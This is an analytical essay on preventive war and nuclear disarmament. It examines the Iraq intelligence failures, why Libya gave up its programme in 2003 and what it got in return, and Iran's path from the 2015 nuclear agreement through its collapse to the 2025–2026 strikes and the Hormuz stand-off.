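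Critics also accuse the administration of misusing intelligence, and the intelligence itself was poor. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts disputed the nuclear claim. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that most of the main judgements were overstated or unsupported. Officials also preferred to call the war "pre-emptive", which means striking an enemy who is about to attack. A critic quoted in *Deliberating Preventive War* complained that this gave the war a legitimacy that the more accurate word, "preventive", would not have.

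Much of this was probably honest error. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that it had found no evidence that political pressure changed the analysts' conclusions about the weapons. Robert Jervis, a scholar of intelligence failures whom Debs and Monteiro quote, thought that no responsible analyst could have concluded at the time that the programmes had ended. The accusation is stronger for the claims about terrorism. In 2008 the Senate committee found that the intelligence did not support official statements that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or that Saddam was ready to give terrorists WMD. In the preventive-war example, this would mean that the analysts got the 0.3 wrong and that mainly political leaders exaggerated the 60.

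## Why did Libya disarm, and what did it receive?

On 19 December 2003, nine months after American troops entered Iraq, Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad 2004) called this a model of how to end a weapons programme by changing a regime's behaviour instead of the regime itself. The regime fell and Gaddafi died less than eight years after the announcement.

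### What Libya had

Gaddafi took power in 1969 and began looking for a bomb the next year. He first tried to buy one, but China, India and Pakistan all refused to sell. Libya then spent heavily on equipment it did not have the staff to run. A Japanese plant for processing uranium arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions, and technicians did not put it together until 1998, according to Pauly's chapter on Libya, *They Will Laugh at Us*. A foreign engineer spent years trying to develop centrifuges at Libya's main research centre, but when he finished in 1992, Libya still could not make one that worked, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*.

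Libya's prospects of building a bomb improved when A. Q. Khan agreed to sell it a whole enrichment plant. Khan had built up Pakistan's enrichment programme and ran a black-market network in nuclear technology. In 1997 Libya ordered 20 complete centrifuges of an old type and parts for another 200. It later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type, in a deal worth $100 million to $200 million. Khan also supplied drawings of a Chinese warhead. If completed, the plant could have produced enough enriched uranium for several bombs a year.

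Very little of this plant existed in 2003. Libya had one working group of nine centrifuges and had tested its machines only without uranium. According to *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013), IAEA inspectors thought Libya was three or four years from starting the plant. Libya also lacked people to operate it and had not begun turning the drawings into a weapon, so a usable bomb was further away still. When American officials announced their success, they described the programme as "much further advanced" than expected, but two years later a presidential commission's report called Libya "an inept bungler".

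Gaddafi's beliefs about the programme matter more for explaining his decision than its actual progress does. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006 and reports the results in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. Some told her the programme had achieved little. But Matuq Matuq, who ran it, and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam both said it had been five years from a weapon. She thinks this was unrealistic, but if they believed it at the time, they thought they were giving up something valuable.

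### From Lockerbie to the BBC China

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. It killed all 259 people on board, 189 of them Americans, and 11 people on the ground. Three years later the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents. Libya would not hand them over, so in 1992 the UN Security Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights in and out of the country. In 1993 the Council froze Libyan funds abroad and restricted sales of oil equipment.

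Libya hinted privately in 1992 that it was willing to discuss its weapons. But the victims' families had become a powerful lobby, and Washington refused to talk until Libya surrendered the suspects. In 1998, as African and Arab governments pressed for an end to the UN sanctions, the United States and Britain proposed a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law. If Libya handed over the suspects, the Security Council would suspend its sanctions, but the separate American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons.

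*Who “Won” Libya?*, by Jentleson and Whytock, reports that Gaddafi wanted reassurance even to hand over the Lockerbie suspects. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had to assure him in writing that the American and British governments would not use the suspects to undermine his regime. Libya handed them over in April 1999, and secret talks between American, British and Libyan officials began the next month. According to Martin Indyk, who led the American side, Libya offered at the first round to end its WMD programmes. The Americans wanted to settle Lockerbie first, and in 2000 they suspended the talks because they feared a leak during the presidential election.

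The talks resumed after the attacks of September 2001, but negotiations on weapons began only in March 2003, after Saif al-Islam had approached British intelligence. The negotiators hid these talks from anyone who might wreck them, including John Bolton and the Israeli government. Just before the first meeting, in a Geneva hotel, the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked into the breakfast room where Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague were waiting, so the colleague went to steer the Libyans to another floor. In September Gaddafi received the two men in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986 and angrily denied having any forbidden weapons.

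In October American and British intelligence had the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, stopped at the Italian port of Taranto. It was carrying five containers of centrifuge equipment listed as "used machine parts". Bolton, who knew about the seizure but not the talks, planned a press conference, and the head of the CIA stopped him. Kappes and his British counterpart, Mark Allen, instead flew to Libya and showed their evidence to Musa Kusa, its intelligence chief. "You are the drowning man and I am the lifeguard," Kappes reportedly told him. Saif al-Islam later said that this discretion had reassured his father, who had feared that the two governments wanted a pretext for war. (Their knowledge had gaps. IAEA officials told the Arms Control Association that another container of centrifuge parts on the same ship had gone unnoticed.)

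Within two weeks Libya let in a team of American and British specialists. Libyan officials told the team about missiles and chemical weapons but insisted that the nuclear work was for electricity. In November Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing the centrifuge plant. During a second visit in early December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted a bomb and handed over the warhead drawings.

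American troops then captured Saddam Hussein, and Gaddafi hesitated. He did not want to look as if he had surrendered, and he feared that the United States would attack once he confessed. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, promised him a positive response in a half-hour telephone call, and Libya then made the announcement. American aircraft began removing the most sensitive equipment in January 2004, and by September everything Khan had supplied was out of the country.

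### Fear, need or diplomacy?

Saddam's capture, five days before Libya gave up its weapons, is poor evidence that force persuaded Gaddafi, though Dick Cheney often cited it. The Libyans had already revealed the most secret parts of their programme, and news of the capture nearly made Gaddafi back out. The invasion of Iraq is harder to dismiss as evidence. Cheney's critics stress that the weapons talks started before the war, but an American army was already gathering in Kuwait when they began.

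Yet Gaddafi's first reaction to fear was usually to keep his weapons. According to his foreign minister, President Bush warned him through the Algerian president after September 2001 to get rid of them or see them destroyed. Gaddafi offered help against terrorism but kept buying from Khan. When the United States accused Iraq, he told the same minister, "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD." He feared that admitting to the weapons would give Washington its case for war. In the 1990s, American threats against two chemical weapons plants had stopped work there (Libya faked a fire at one) without ending the programme.

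Economic need doesn't easily explain why Libya disarmed when it did. Sanctions, low oil prices and bad management hurt the country most in the 1990s. Output fell 30 percent in 1993, inflation reached 50 percent in 1994, and Gaddafi survived a coup attempt and an Islamist revolt. Yet he was ordering centrifuges in those years. By the time he gave up the programme, the UN sanctions had ended and oil revenue had risen from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year from 2000 to 2003.

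Sanctions could still have mattered, because American companies had built much of Libya's oil industry and Libya could not modernise it without them. The head of its national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were searching junkyards for parts to recondition. Jentleson and Whytock think such difficulties strengthened the officials who wanted foreign investment against those who wanted to keep defying the West. In 1998 Gaddafi sided with the first group. He was still trying to stay in power, but he now expected trade to help him do that better than isolation.

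Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force was a factor in Libya's decision to disarm, but probably not the most important one. They credit a balance of pressure and diplomacy, which requires demands that the available pressure can support, rewards tied to concessions, and a credible penalty for refusal. The Reagan administration failed because it wanted to remove Gaddafi but had only limited means of doing so. Under the first President Bush and for most of Clinton's presidency, Washington asked for less and had UN support, but offered little in return. The secret talks that began in 1999 met all three conditions.

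Jentleson and Whytock's account fits the sequence of events well, although it is easier to recognise a balanced strategy after it has worked. They say Washington stopped trying to overthrow Gaddafi in 1991, when Bush suspended a covert operation against him and the Lockerbie demands allowed him to stay in power, while Pauly dates the change to 1998. Libyan officials later told Braut-Hegghammer that they had continued to fear overthrow after the Lockerbie charges, so even if American aims changed in 1991, the Libyans did not believe it.

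Economic need seems to best explain why Gaddafi wanted a deal, because he had been exploring one since 1992. It explains much less about why he accepted one in December 2003. By then the United States and Britain had caught him buying centrifuges, he had watched the invasion of Iraq, and Blair and Bush had personally told him that confessing would be safe.

### Pauly's seven episodes

Pauly tests the importance of such promises, which he calls assurances, by rating seven points in the dispute.

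| Episode | Believability of the threat | Severity of the threat | Believability of the assurance | Nuclear concession? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, inspections begin | Low | Low | Not rated | No |
| 1986, American air strikes | High | High | Low | No |
| 1995, Libya revives its programme | High | High | Low | No |
| 1998, Lockerbie compromise | High | Medium | Low | No |
| 2001, after the September attacks | Higher | High | Low | No |
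| March 2003, eve of the Iraq war | Higher | Higher | Lower | No |
| December 2003, final deal | Higher | Higher | High | Yes |

Libya made a nuclear concession only when it found both the threat and the assurance believable. The most informative comparison is between March and December 2003, because Pauly rates the threat the same in both months and only the assurance differs.

But other things besides the assurance changed in those nine months. Libya settled the Lockerbie case for $2.7 billion, and the seizure of the *BBC China* showed that foreign spies had penetrated Khan's network. Gaddafi could no longer expect to finish the programme in secret, so it was worth less to him in December than in March. He might have given it up for that reason even if the promises had not improved.

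The table also contains only one success. Pauly thinks the 1986 and 1995 refusals had more to do with the size of the American demand, since Gaddafi could not satisfy a government that wanted him gone. Without those two and 1980, when the threat was weak, four episodes remain, all involving the same ruler. Pauly rated the episodes knowing how each one ended, and he acknowledges that he has little direct evidence of how Tripoli read some of the signals. Few American documents are open yet, and nobody knows what happened to many of the Libyan ones. We also cannot tell from the coding how much assurance was necessary. Pauly rates the assurance as "high", though the Libyans had asked for non-aggression pacts and got a letter from Bush and a telephone call from Blair.

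### What Libya received

Libya got most of the diplomatic and economic openings it had sought:

- In 2004 the United States lifted its travel ban and most of its economic sanctions, and sent diplomats back to Tripoli.
- In 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of states that sponsor terrorism.
- In June 2006 Britain signed a joint letter in which each country promised not to use force against the other's territory or political independence.
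- In October 2007 other governments elected Libya to a two-year term on the Security Council.

The Libyan officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed nonetheless said they felt cheated and humiliated. They had expected a broad economic revival, which did not come, and they complained of being treated as second-class members of international bodies. They also resented the suggestion that they had given in out of fear. Most importantly, they had wanted but never got an American guarantee of the regime's survival. Saif al-Islam told her that one of his father's greatest worries in 2003 was that the West might one day support a popular uprising against him.

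### The war of 2011

That uprising began in eastern Libya in February 2011, during a wave of revolts across the Arab world. Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters and then fought armed rebels. On 17 March, as his troops advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. American, British and French forces began bombing two days later. NATO then ran a seven-month campaign, whose justification Wedgwood and Dorn (2015) examine in *NATO's Libya Campaign 2011*. By April the American, British and French leaders were saying publicly that Gaddafi had to leave power. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit his convoy near Sirte, and rebels then captured and killed him.

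Pauly thinks that the intervention broke the bargain of 2003. Britain had promised in writing not to use force, and the United States had led Gaddafi to believe that disarming would keep him safe. A defender of the intervention could answer that nobody had promised to let him kill Libyans, and that the Security Council had authorised the bombing. Both arguments have some force, but the American officials who made the decision barely considered whether they were breaking the bargain. According to *New York Times* interviews with more than half a dozen participants, nobody in the White House Situation Room debated what message the war would send to other governments that Washington wanted to disarm. President Obama recalls in his memoir that a few younger staff members did worry that countries like Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons.

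People still disagree about how much danger civilians were in. *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016), which defends the intervention, puts the death toll before the bombing at 1,000 or more and cites the Security Council's February warning of possible crimes against humanity. In the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, Alan Kuperman argues that the rebels were armed and violent from the start and that Gaddafi did not target civilians. He also thinks that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow Gaddafi and made the war about six times longer. Kuperman is persuasive about NATO's aim, since the campaign continued until the regime had fallen. But that explains how the war developed, not how it began, and without the revolt there would almost certainly have been no war.

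### What other governments concluded

North Korea gave the distinction little weight. In March 2011, days after the bombing began, its foreign ministry described Libya's nuclear disarmament as "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". According to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*, North Korea's state news agency in 2016 blamed the fall of both Saddam and Gaddafi on their having given up their nuclear programmes.

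Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said Gaddafi had handed over his nuclear facilities like a child offered a chocolate. He said Iran had instead increased its own nuclear efforts. Common Dreams' *Libya Intervention More Questionable in Rear View Mirror* (2013) reports that Iranian hard-liners also cited Libya in 2013 to argue against concessions in talks with the major powers.

The Libyan precedent also embarrassed Washington. In April 2018 Bolton, by then Donald Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" of 2003 and 2004 for North Korea. He meant the rapid removal of weapons and equipment, but North Korean officials responded furiously, citing Gaddafi's fate, and Trump briefly cancelled his summit with Kim Jong Un.

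These statements are weaker evidence of Libya's influence than they appear. North Korea had tested two bombs before anyone attacked Libya, and a government that wants to keep its weapons will cite whatever precedent helps. Iran made a nuclear agreement in 2015 despite Khamenei's remarks. Libya's example probably made both governments demand more for any concession, but it is hard to show that it changed a decision by either.

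### Would keeping the programme have saved Gaddafi?

A finished bomb might well have deterred the 2011 intervention. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, thinks that other states would have been much more reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed Libya. But Gaddafi had no bomb to give up, and he probably would not have built one by 2011 even if he had kept the programme, because it had failed repeatedly for three decades and American and British intelligence had exposed its main supplier.

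Suppose, for illustration, that refusing the deal would have given Qaddafi a 10 percent chance of having a usable bomb by 2011. Even if a bomb would certainly have kept NATO out, he gave up at most a 10 percent chance of protection by disarming. If refusing would have raised the risk of an earlier American attack by more than 10 percentage points, he was right to disarm, even though it ended badly.

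Disarmament also made the civil war less dangerous for everyone else. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued in 2011 that, whatever chaos followed Gaddafi, nobody could use a nuclear weapon or steal what remained of the programme. This was slightly too optimistic, since about 2.5 tons of natural uranium went missing from a Libyan site in 2023, though local forces said they had recovered it. But natural uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb, and Libya no longer had the centrifuges to do that.

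A government that already has nuclear weapons faces a very different choice. North Korea would be giving up a working deterrent in return for promises like the ones Gaddafi received, so it can reasonably refuse even if he was right to disarm in 2003.

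## What brought Iran to the 2015 agreement, and why did it not last?

In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits and inspections, most of them for a fixed number of years, and the other governments lifted their nuclear sanctions. Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges at the time, whereas Libya had one working group of nine when it gave up its programme. The agreement let Iran keep about a third of its centrifuges.

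### The exposure of Natanz

Iran's interest in a bomb revived during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons against Iranian troops. Pauly dates the start of Iran's secret enrichment work to 1985 and its first purchases from A. Q. Khan to 1987. Around 2000, senior Iranian leaders approved a $100 million plan called AMAD to build five nuclear warheads. The details of the plan come from files that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Israel chose which files outsiders could see, but those files largely match what the IAEA had already reported.

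In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. According to Pauly, the Israeli government had leaked the discovery to the group. Britain, France and Germany offered talks, and in October 2003, with an American army in neighboring Iraq, Iran suspended enrichment and accepted tougher inspections. It also secretly halted the AMAD plan, though it continued some weapons research that it could pass off as civilian.

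The European governments could offer Iran trade but could not promise that the United States would leave it alone. Washington stayed out of the talks and insisted that Iran give up enrichment entirely. In 2003 Iran reportedly sent the Americans a letter proposing wide-ranging negotiations and asking first that they stop trying to change Iran's political system. Washington did not reply. The European talks failed in 2005, the year Iranians elected the hard-liner Mahmoud Ahmadinejad as president, and by January 2006 Iran was enriching again. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed the first UN sanctions that December.

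### Sanctions, sabotage and threats of attack

The early sanctions covered nuclear trade and some banks, and did limited harm. Hassan Rouhani, later Iran's president, estimated that they raised the cost of imports by 10 to 30 percent. From 2010 the United States and Europe targeted Iran's oil income and its access to foreign banks. A foreign bank that dealt with Iran's central bank could no longer do business in the United States, so most stopped dealing with Iran. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. American law also trapped much of the remaining oil revenue in accounts abroad.

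These measures badly hurt Iran's economy. Crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013. From 2012 to 2014 the economy shrank by 9 percent, the currency lost 56 percent of its value, and inflation reached 40 percent. The government's own mismanagement caused some of this, but Rouhani blamed the nuclear dispute when he ran for president in 2013. He said, "It's good to have centrifuges running, provided people's lives and sustenance are also spinning."

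Sanctions gave Iran a reason to negotiate, but for years they did not stop it from expanding its enrichment program, which gave it more to bargain with. In April 2006 Iran announced that it had enriched uranium in a single group of 164 centrifuges. By July 2015 it had more than 19,000, of which about 10,200 were enriching. It had also begun enriching to 20 percent, well above the level used in power stations.

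Sabotage did not stop this growth either. In late 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet began to damage centrifuges at Natanz by making them spin at the wrong speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, and neither government has published an account of the damage. The worm may have delayed the programme, but Iran later installed thousands more centrifuges.

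The United States and Israel also threatened to bomb the plants. Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, wanted to strike before the programme entered a "zone of immunity", in which an Israeli attack would do too little damage to be worth the risk. But Israel had too few tanker aircraft to refuel its jets and no bomb that could destroy Fordow, an enrichment plant about 67 metres inside a mountain. The United States withheld the tankers and the heavy bombs because it did not want Israel to start a war. It improved its own 30,000-pound bomb and moved aircraft to the Gulf where Iran could see them.

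Pauly points out that Iran began serious bargaining only after the danger of an Israeli attack had passed, which counts against the view that fear of attack produced the agreement. The timing is less decisive than he suggests. The debate in Israel about attacking died down in mid-2012, and American and Iranian officials first met secretly in Oman that summer, while the American threat was still growing. The oil embargo also began that year, and Ahmadinejad's government was already looking for sanctions relief. Sanctions probably best explain why Iran started talking, but not what made a deal possible.

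### The American shift on enrichment

In August 2013, soon after Rouhani took office, American officials told Iran they would consider letting it keep a very limited enrichment programme under close inspection. An interim deal followed in November. Its text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, says a final settlement would include "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". In the meantime, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent, dilute its 20 percent uranium and install no new centrifuges. In return, it got access to $7 billion of its frozen money.

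Richard Nephew, who worked on sanctions at the State Department, told Pauly that the enrichment offer mattered less to Iran than Americans think, because Iran had long assumed it would keep some centrifuges. A 2006 proposal from the six powers had already allowed for this eventually, but Iran had to stop enriching before talks could begin. Obama dropped that precondition in 2009 but still demanded an end to enrichment. The 2013 deal let Iran keep enriching during negotiations, which was a large change for a government that had spent a decade calling enrichment its right. Nephew may be right that Iran expected the concession, but it is hard to see how a deal could have happened without it.

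### What Iran agreed to

The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* lists the main terms. Most of the time limits ran from 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required first steps.

| Subject | Before the agreement | Under the agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 20% until the interim deal | 3.67% | 15 years |
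| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | More than 19,000 installed | 6,104 installed, 5,060 of them enriching | 10 years |
| Fordow | 2,700 centrifuges | No uranium allowed in the plant | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | Unfinished; could have made plutonium for about two bombs a year | New core that makes far less | No new heavy-water reactors for 15 years; used fuel leaves Iran permanently |
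| Centrifuge factories | No continuous monitoring | Continuous monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium mines and mills | No continuous monitoring | Continuous monitoring | 25 years |

American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year, which they thought was long enough to detect Iran rushing to build a bomb and destroy the plants before it succeeded. According to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*, part of a guide written in support of the agreement, the deal lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to more than twelve.

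The extra time came from cutting both Iran's centrifuges and its stockpile of enriched uranium. The earlier estimate was based on Iran using all 19,000 centrifuges it had installed. With 5,060, the same work would take almost four times as long, or roughly eight to eleven months instead of two to three. This rough calculation treats all the machines as equal, although about a thousand of them were a better model. The smaller stockpile added the rest of the time. Iran needed about 1,200 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent as the raw material for one bomb. A summary by Senator Manchin's office puts its old stockpile at 10,000 kg, enough for about eight bombs. The permitted 300 kg was a quarter of what one bomb required, so Iran would have had to repeat most of the slow early enrichment.

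Inspectors could visit the declared enrichment plants every day. To build a bomb in secret, Iran would therefore have needed a second, undetected supply chain, from uranium ore to centrifuges. If inspectors asked to see an undeclared site and Iran refused, a commission of the parties could order it to open the site within 24 days. Five of the commission's eight votes were enough, so the Americans and Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

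The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) made it unusually easy to bring sanctions back. Normally any permanent member of the Council can veto sanctions. Under this resolution, if one of the parties complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the Council had 30 days to vote on keeping the sanctions lifted, and a single veto would restore them. Iran had no comparable protection if the United States broke the deal, and its main remedy was to stop keeping its own side.

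### How Washington reassured Iran

Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, told his negotiators not to trust American promises. Once the Americans have what they want, he said, "they will laugh at you". Pauly argues that Iran conceded anyway because the Obama administration made its promises more believable.

Iran feared that Washington would lift the nuclear sanctions and then reimpose them on other grounds. The fear was reasonable, because American officials had been adding sanctions since 1979 over terrorism, missiles, human rights and the nuclear programme. They had accused Iran's central bank of money laundering, for example, when their real target was the nuclear programme. The negotiators kept the bank's money-laundering designation but freed its foreign assets and reconnected it to SWIFT. Under the agreement, reimposing the same sanctions on other grounds would also count as a violation.

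Congress was another worry. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that a future president could cancel the deal "with the stroke of a pen". The White House could not get the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty requires, so it negotiated a law that let Congress review the agreement but required two-thirds of both houses to block it over the president's veto. Iranian officials watched the bill closely, and it passed two months before the agreement was finished.

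Iran also feared that a confession about its past weapons work would be used against it, as Gaddafi had feared in Libya. Washington didn't insist on a confession, because American intelligence agencies already knew about the AMAD plan. "We knew, and they knew that we knew," recalled Jake Sullivan, who had led the first secret talks. The negotiators settled instead for new limits and a few inspections of old sites.

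Most of this evidence comes from American officials, who had an interest in defending the deal, and no Iranian records show how Tehran understood their signals. Pauly also acknowledges that Iran's concessions in 2003 came without any such reassurance. The years after 2018 are a better test of his argument.

### The critics' case

The critics' most serious objection was that the limits expired. From the eighth year Iran could start building advanced centrifuges, though until the end of the tenth it had to leave out the rotors, which the machines need to run. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, said this would give Iran a "surge capacity" once the first restrictions ended. *Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the United States Institute of Peace, reports an expectation that Iran's breakout time would fall to a few days or weeks if it expanded as planned after the fifteenth year.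 The agreement might then have left Iran closer to a bomb in 2031 than it was in 2015, with a healthier economy and no nuclear sanctions.

Supporters replied that the more intrusive inspection rules and the ban on weapons work had no end date. This is true, but inspections are much less useful if a country can produce the material for a bomb before other governments have time to react. The agreement's value depended on what the parties did with the time it gave them. They might have negotiated an extension, or Iran might have become less hostile, but the text required neither.

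Critics also complained that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, an objection John Bolton made repeatedly. Iran's economy grew by 13.4 percent in 2016, mostly because it could sell oil again, and the deal didn't limit how the government spent the money. Obama had deliberately left missiles and armed groups out of the deal, since Iran might have refused to give up centrifuges if it expected to remain under sanctions over missiles. A broader agreement would have been better for the United States and Israel, but there's little sign that Iran would have accepted one. Still, the deal's narrowness gave its opponents in Washington plenty of reasons to abandon it.

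### Withdrawal and 60 percent enrichment

*Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) found Iran "largely adhering" to the nuclear limits after two years, though pressing against some of them. Donald Trump had called the agreement the worst ever, and in May 2018 he withdrew the United States from it and restored the sanctions. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's twelve demands also covered the missiles and the armed groups, which Obama had kept out of the talks.

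American negotiators had expected the other parties to hold the United States to the deal. But European companies that traded with Iran now risked losing access to the American market, and most chose to keep that access. Iran was exporting a little over a million barrels of oil a day when it agreed to the interim deal in 2013. Its exports were back at that level by mid-2018 and had fallen below half a million barrels a day by 2020.

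Pauly calls this a natural experiment, because the sanctions hurt at least as much as before but Iran did not give in. He concludes that Iran no longer believed concessions would bring relief. That is plausible, but the United States was also demanding far more than in 2013, and Iran may have been waiting for the 2020 election.

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the United States withdrew. In January 2019 American intelligence agencies still thought that the agreement had extended the breakout time from a few months to about one year (Arms Control Association, 2021). Iran then began to exceed the limits in reversible steps, and by December 2020 the breakout time was down to three or four months. Iran restarted enrichment at Fordow and raised the level to 20 percent and then, in 2021, to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons-grade uranium. The withdrawal brought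 forward by a decade much of what the critics had worried would happen after 2031.

President Biden began talks to revive the agreement in 2021, but they failed. The negotiators settled most of the technical questions, but Iran wanted a written commitment that no later president would withdraw as Trump had. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

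### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

After Trump returned to office in 2025, the United States and Iran held several rounds of talks. The talks collapsed in June, when Israel attacked Iran and began a twelve-day war in which American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, a few weeks before their right to do so expired. The sanctions were back in force by the end of September.

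The last talks before the next war took place in Geneva on 26 February 2026. KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026), an NPR report, describes the two sides as still far apart. Trump wanted Iran to stop all enrichment, cut back its long-range missiles and stop supporting armed groups. Iran would discuss only its nuclear programme, insisted on enriching and refused to send its uranium abroad. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, still reported "significant progress" and said technical talks would continue in Vienna the following week.

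Two days later the United States and Israel attacked. JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile* reports that the opening strike killed Khamenei. Iran retaliated, and the two sides declared a temporary truce in April. In mid-June they signed a memorandum meant to end the fighting, but its terms were in dispute. Al-Monitor's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* (2026) reports that Israel said Trump had promised to strip Iran of its enriched uranium, while Iran's official news agency said this was not under discussion. Fighting resumed fifteen days after the ceasefire, according to Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi.

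Since then, violence has been sporadic and has not returned to the scale of the first weeks. The Ukrainian news article *Трамп заявив, що США більше не потрібна угода з Іраном* (РБК-Україна) reports that in November American forces struck a cargo ship running their naval blockade, and that Iran said it had launched drones at a base in Bahrain.

### The uranium under the rubble

The main nuclear dispute is now over the uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent before the 2025 strikes. The Associated Press reports that there are 440 kg of it, probably buried under the bombed sites. It contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 kg as enough for a bomb, so Iran could make roughly ten bombs if it recovered the material and enriched it further.

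Trump said in April that American forces would go in and get Iran's enriched uranium. Iran's deputy foreign minister told the Associated Press that sending it to the United States was a "non-starter". By late November the talks had stalled on this point. Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'* relays a report that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and never resume enrichment. Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the material but would not let it leave the country, according to ETV Bharat's Urdu-language report *یورینیم تنازع پر امریکہ ایران مذاکرات تعطل کا شکار* (2026).

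In 2015 Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium. One likely reason it refuses to do so again is that the stockpile is the most valuable thing it has left to trade. Araghchi also doubts that a trade would hold. According to Republic World, he asked why Iran should sign an agreement that might be broken within two months, with fighting resuming. He had reason to ask, because Israel and the United States had by then attacked Iran twice during negotiations.

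### The Strait of Hormuz

Before the war, about a fifth of all traded oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Iran closed the strait during the war, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. In September the two governments discussed reopening the strait in exchange for lifting the blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026).

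Iran and the United States could not agree on who should move first. Iran proposed a seven-day sequence in which Washington would carry out its commitments before the strait reopened, and mediators later shortened it to two days. Araghchi said in November that the Americans had rejected the shorter version. Iran has seven conditions for reopening the strait, including an end to the blockade, the lifting of sanctions and the release of frozen money.

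On 1 December Trump said he was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form". The same day Iran's chief negotiator threatened to stop all oil exports from the Gulf if the blockade continued, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Qatar, one of the mediators, said the two sides were still exchanging messages. Three days later the head of Iran's security council repeated that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met all seven conditions, according to *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

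Iran therefore gained considerable leverage over a superpower without having a bomb. In the bargaining model, this leverage worked as a bomb would, by making war more harmful to the stronger side. North Korea's artillery near Seoul had the same effect and helped prevent an American attack, but the danger to the strait did not prevent the attack on Iran. This may be partly because Iran exported its own oil through the strait, so closing it looked self-destructive. Once American and Israeli forces had killed its leader and the US Navy was stopping its tankers, Iran had much less to lose by closing the strait.

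This leverage has also weakened. In November the Gulf's oil producers exported about 13 million barrels a day, roughly 80 percent of the pre-war level, and about two-thirds of that went through the strait in convoys protected by the US Navy. Ship traffic has recovered less. *Пробив*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, cites a count that puts it about 65 percent below its pre-war level in mid-November. Both figures can be right because some of the oil goes by other routes and a few large tankers can carry a great deal. The stand-off is hurting Iran badly. Its consumer prices were 88.7 percent higher in October than a year earlier, and food prices had more than doubled.

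### Did the strikes delay a bomb or make one more likely?

The 2025 strikes clearly interrupted enrichment. In February 2026 Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said that Iran was not enriching uranium, and Iran said it had not done so since June. That is at least eight months without enrichment, which neither sanctions nor sabotage had achieved. The strikes left much of the programme in ruins, but how long Iran would need to rebuild is much less certain, because nobody outside Iran can inspect the damage properly.

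The strikes probably made a bomb harder to build, but they also made it harder to know whether Iran was building one, because Iran stopped letting IAEA inspectors visit the bombed sites. Under the 2015 agreement, inspectors could measure the enrichment level at Natanz while the centrifuges ran. In early 2026, outsiders were guessing from satellite photographs of two of the bombed sites that Iran was trying to recover material. American officials have since accused Iran of developing chemical and biological weapons, and Iran has compared the charge to the false claims about Iraq.

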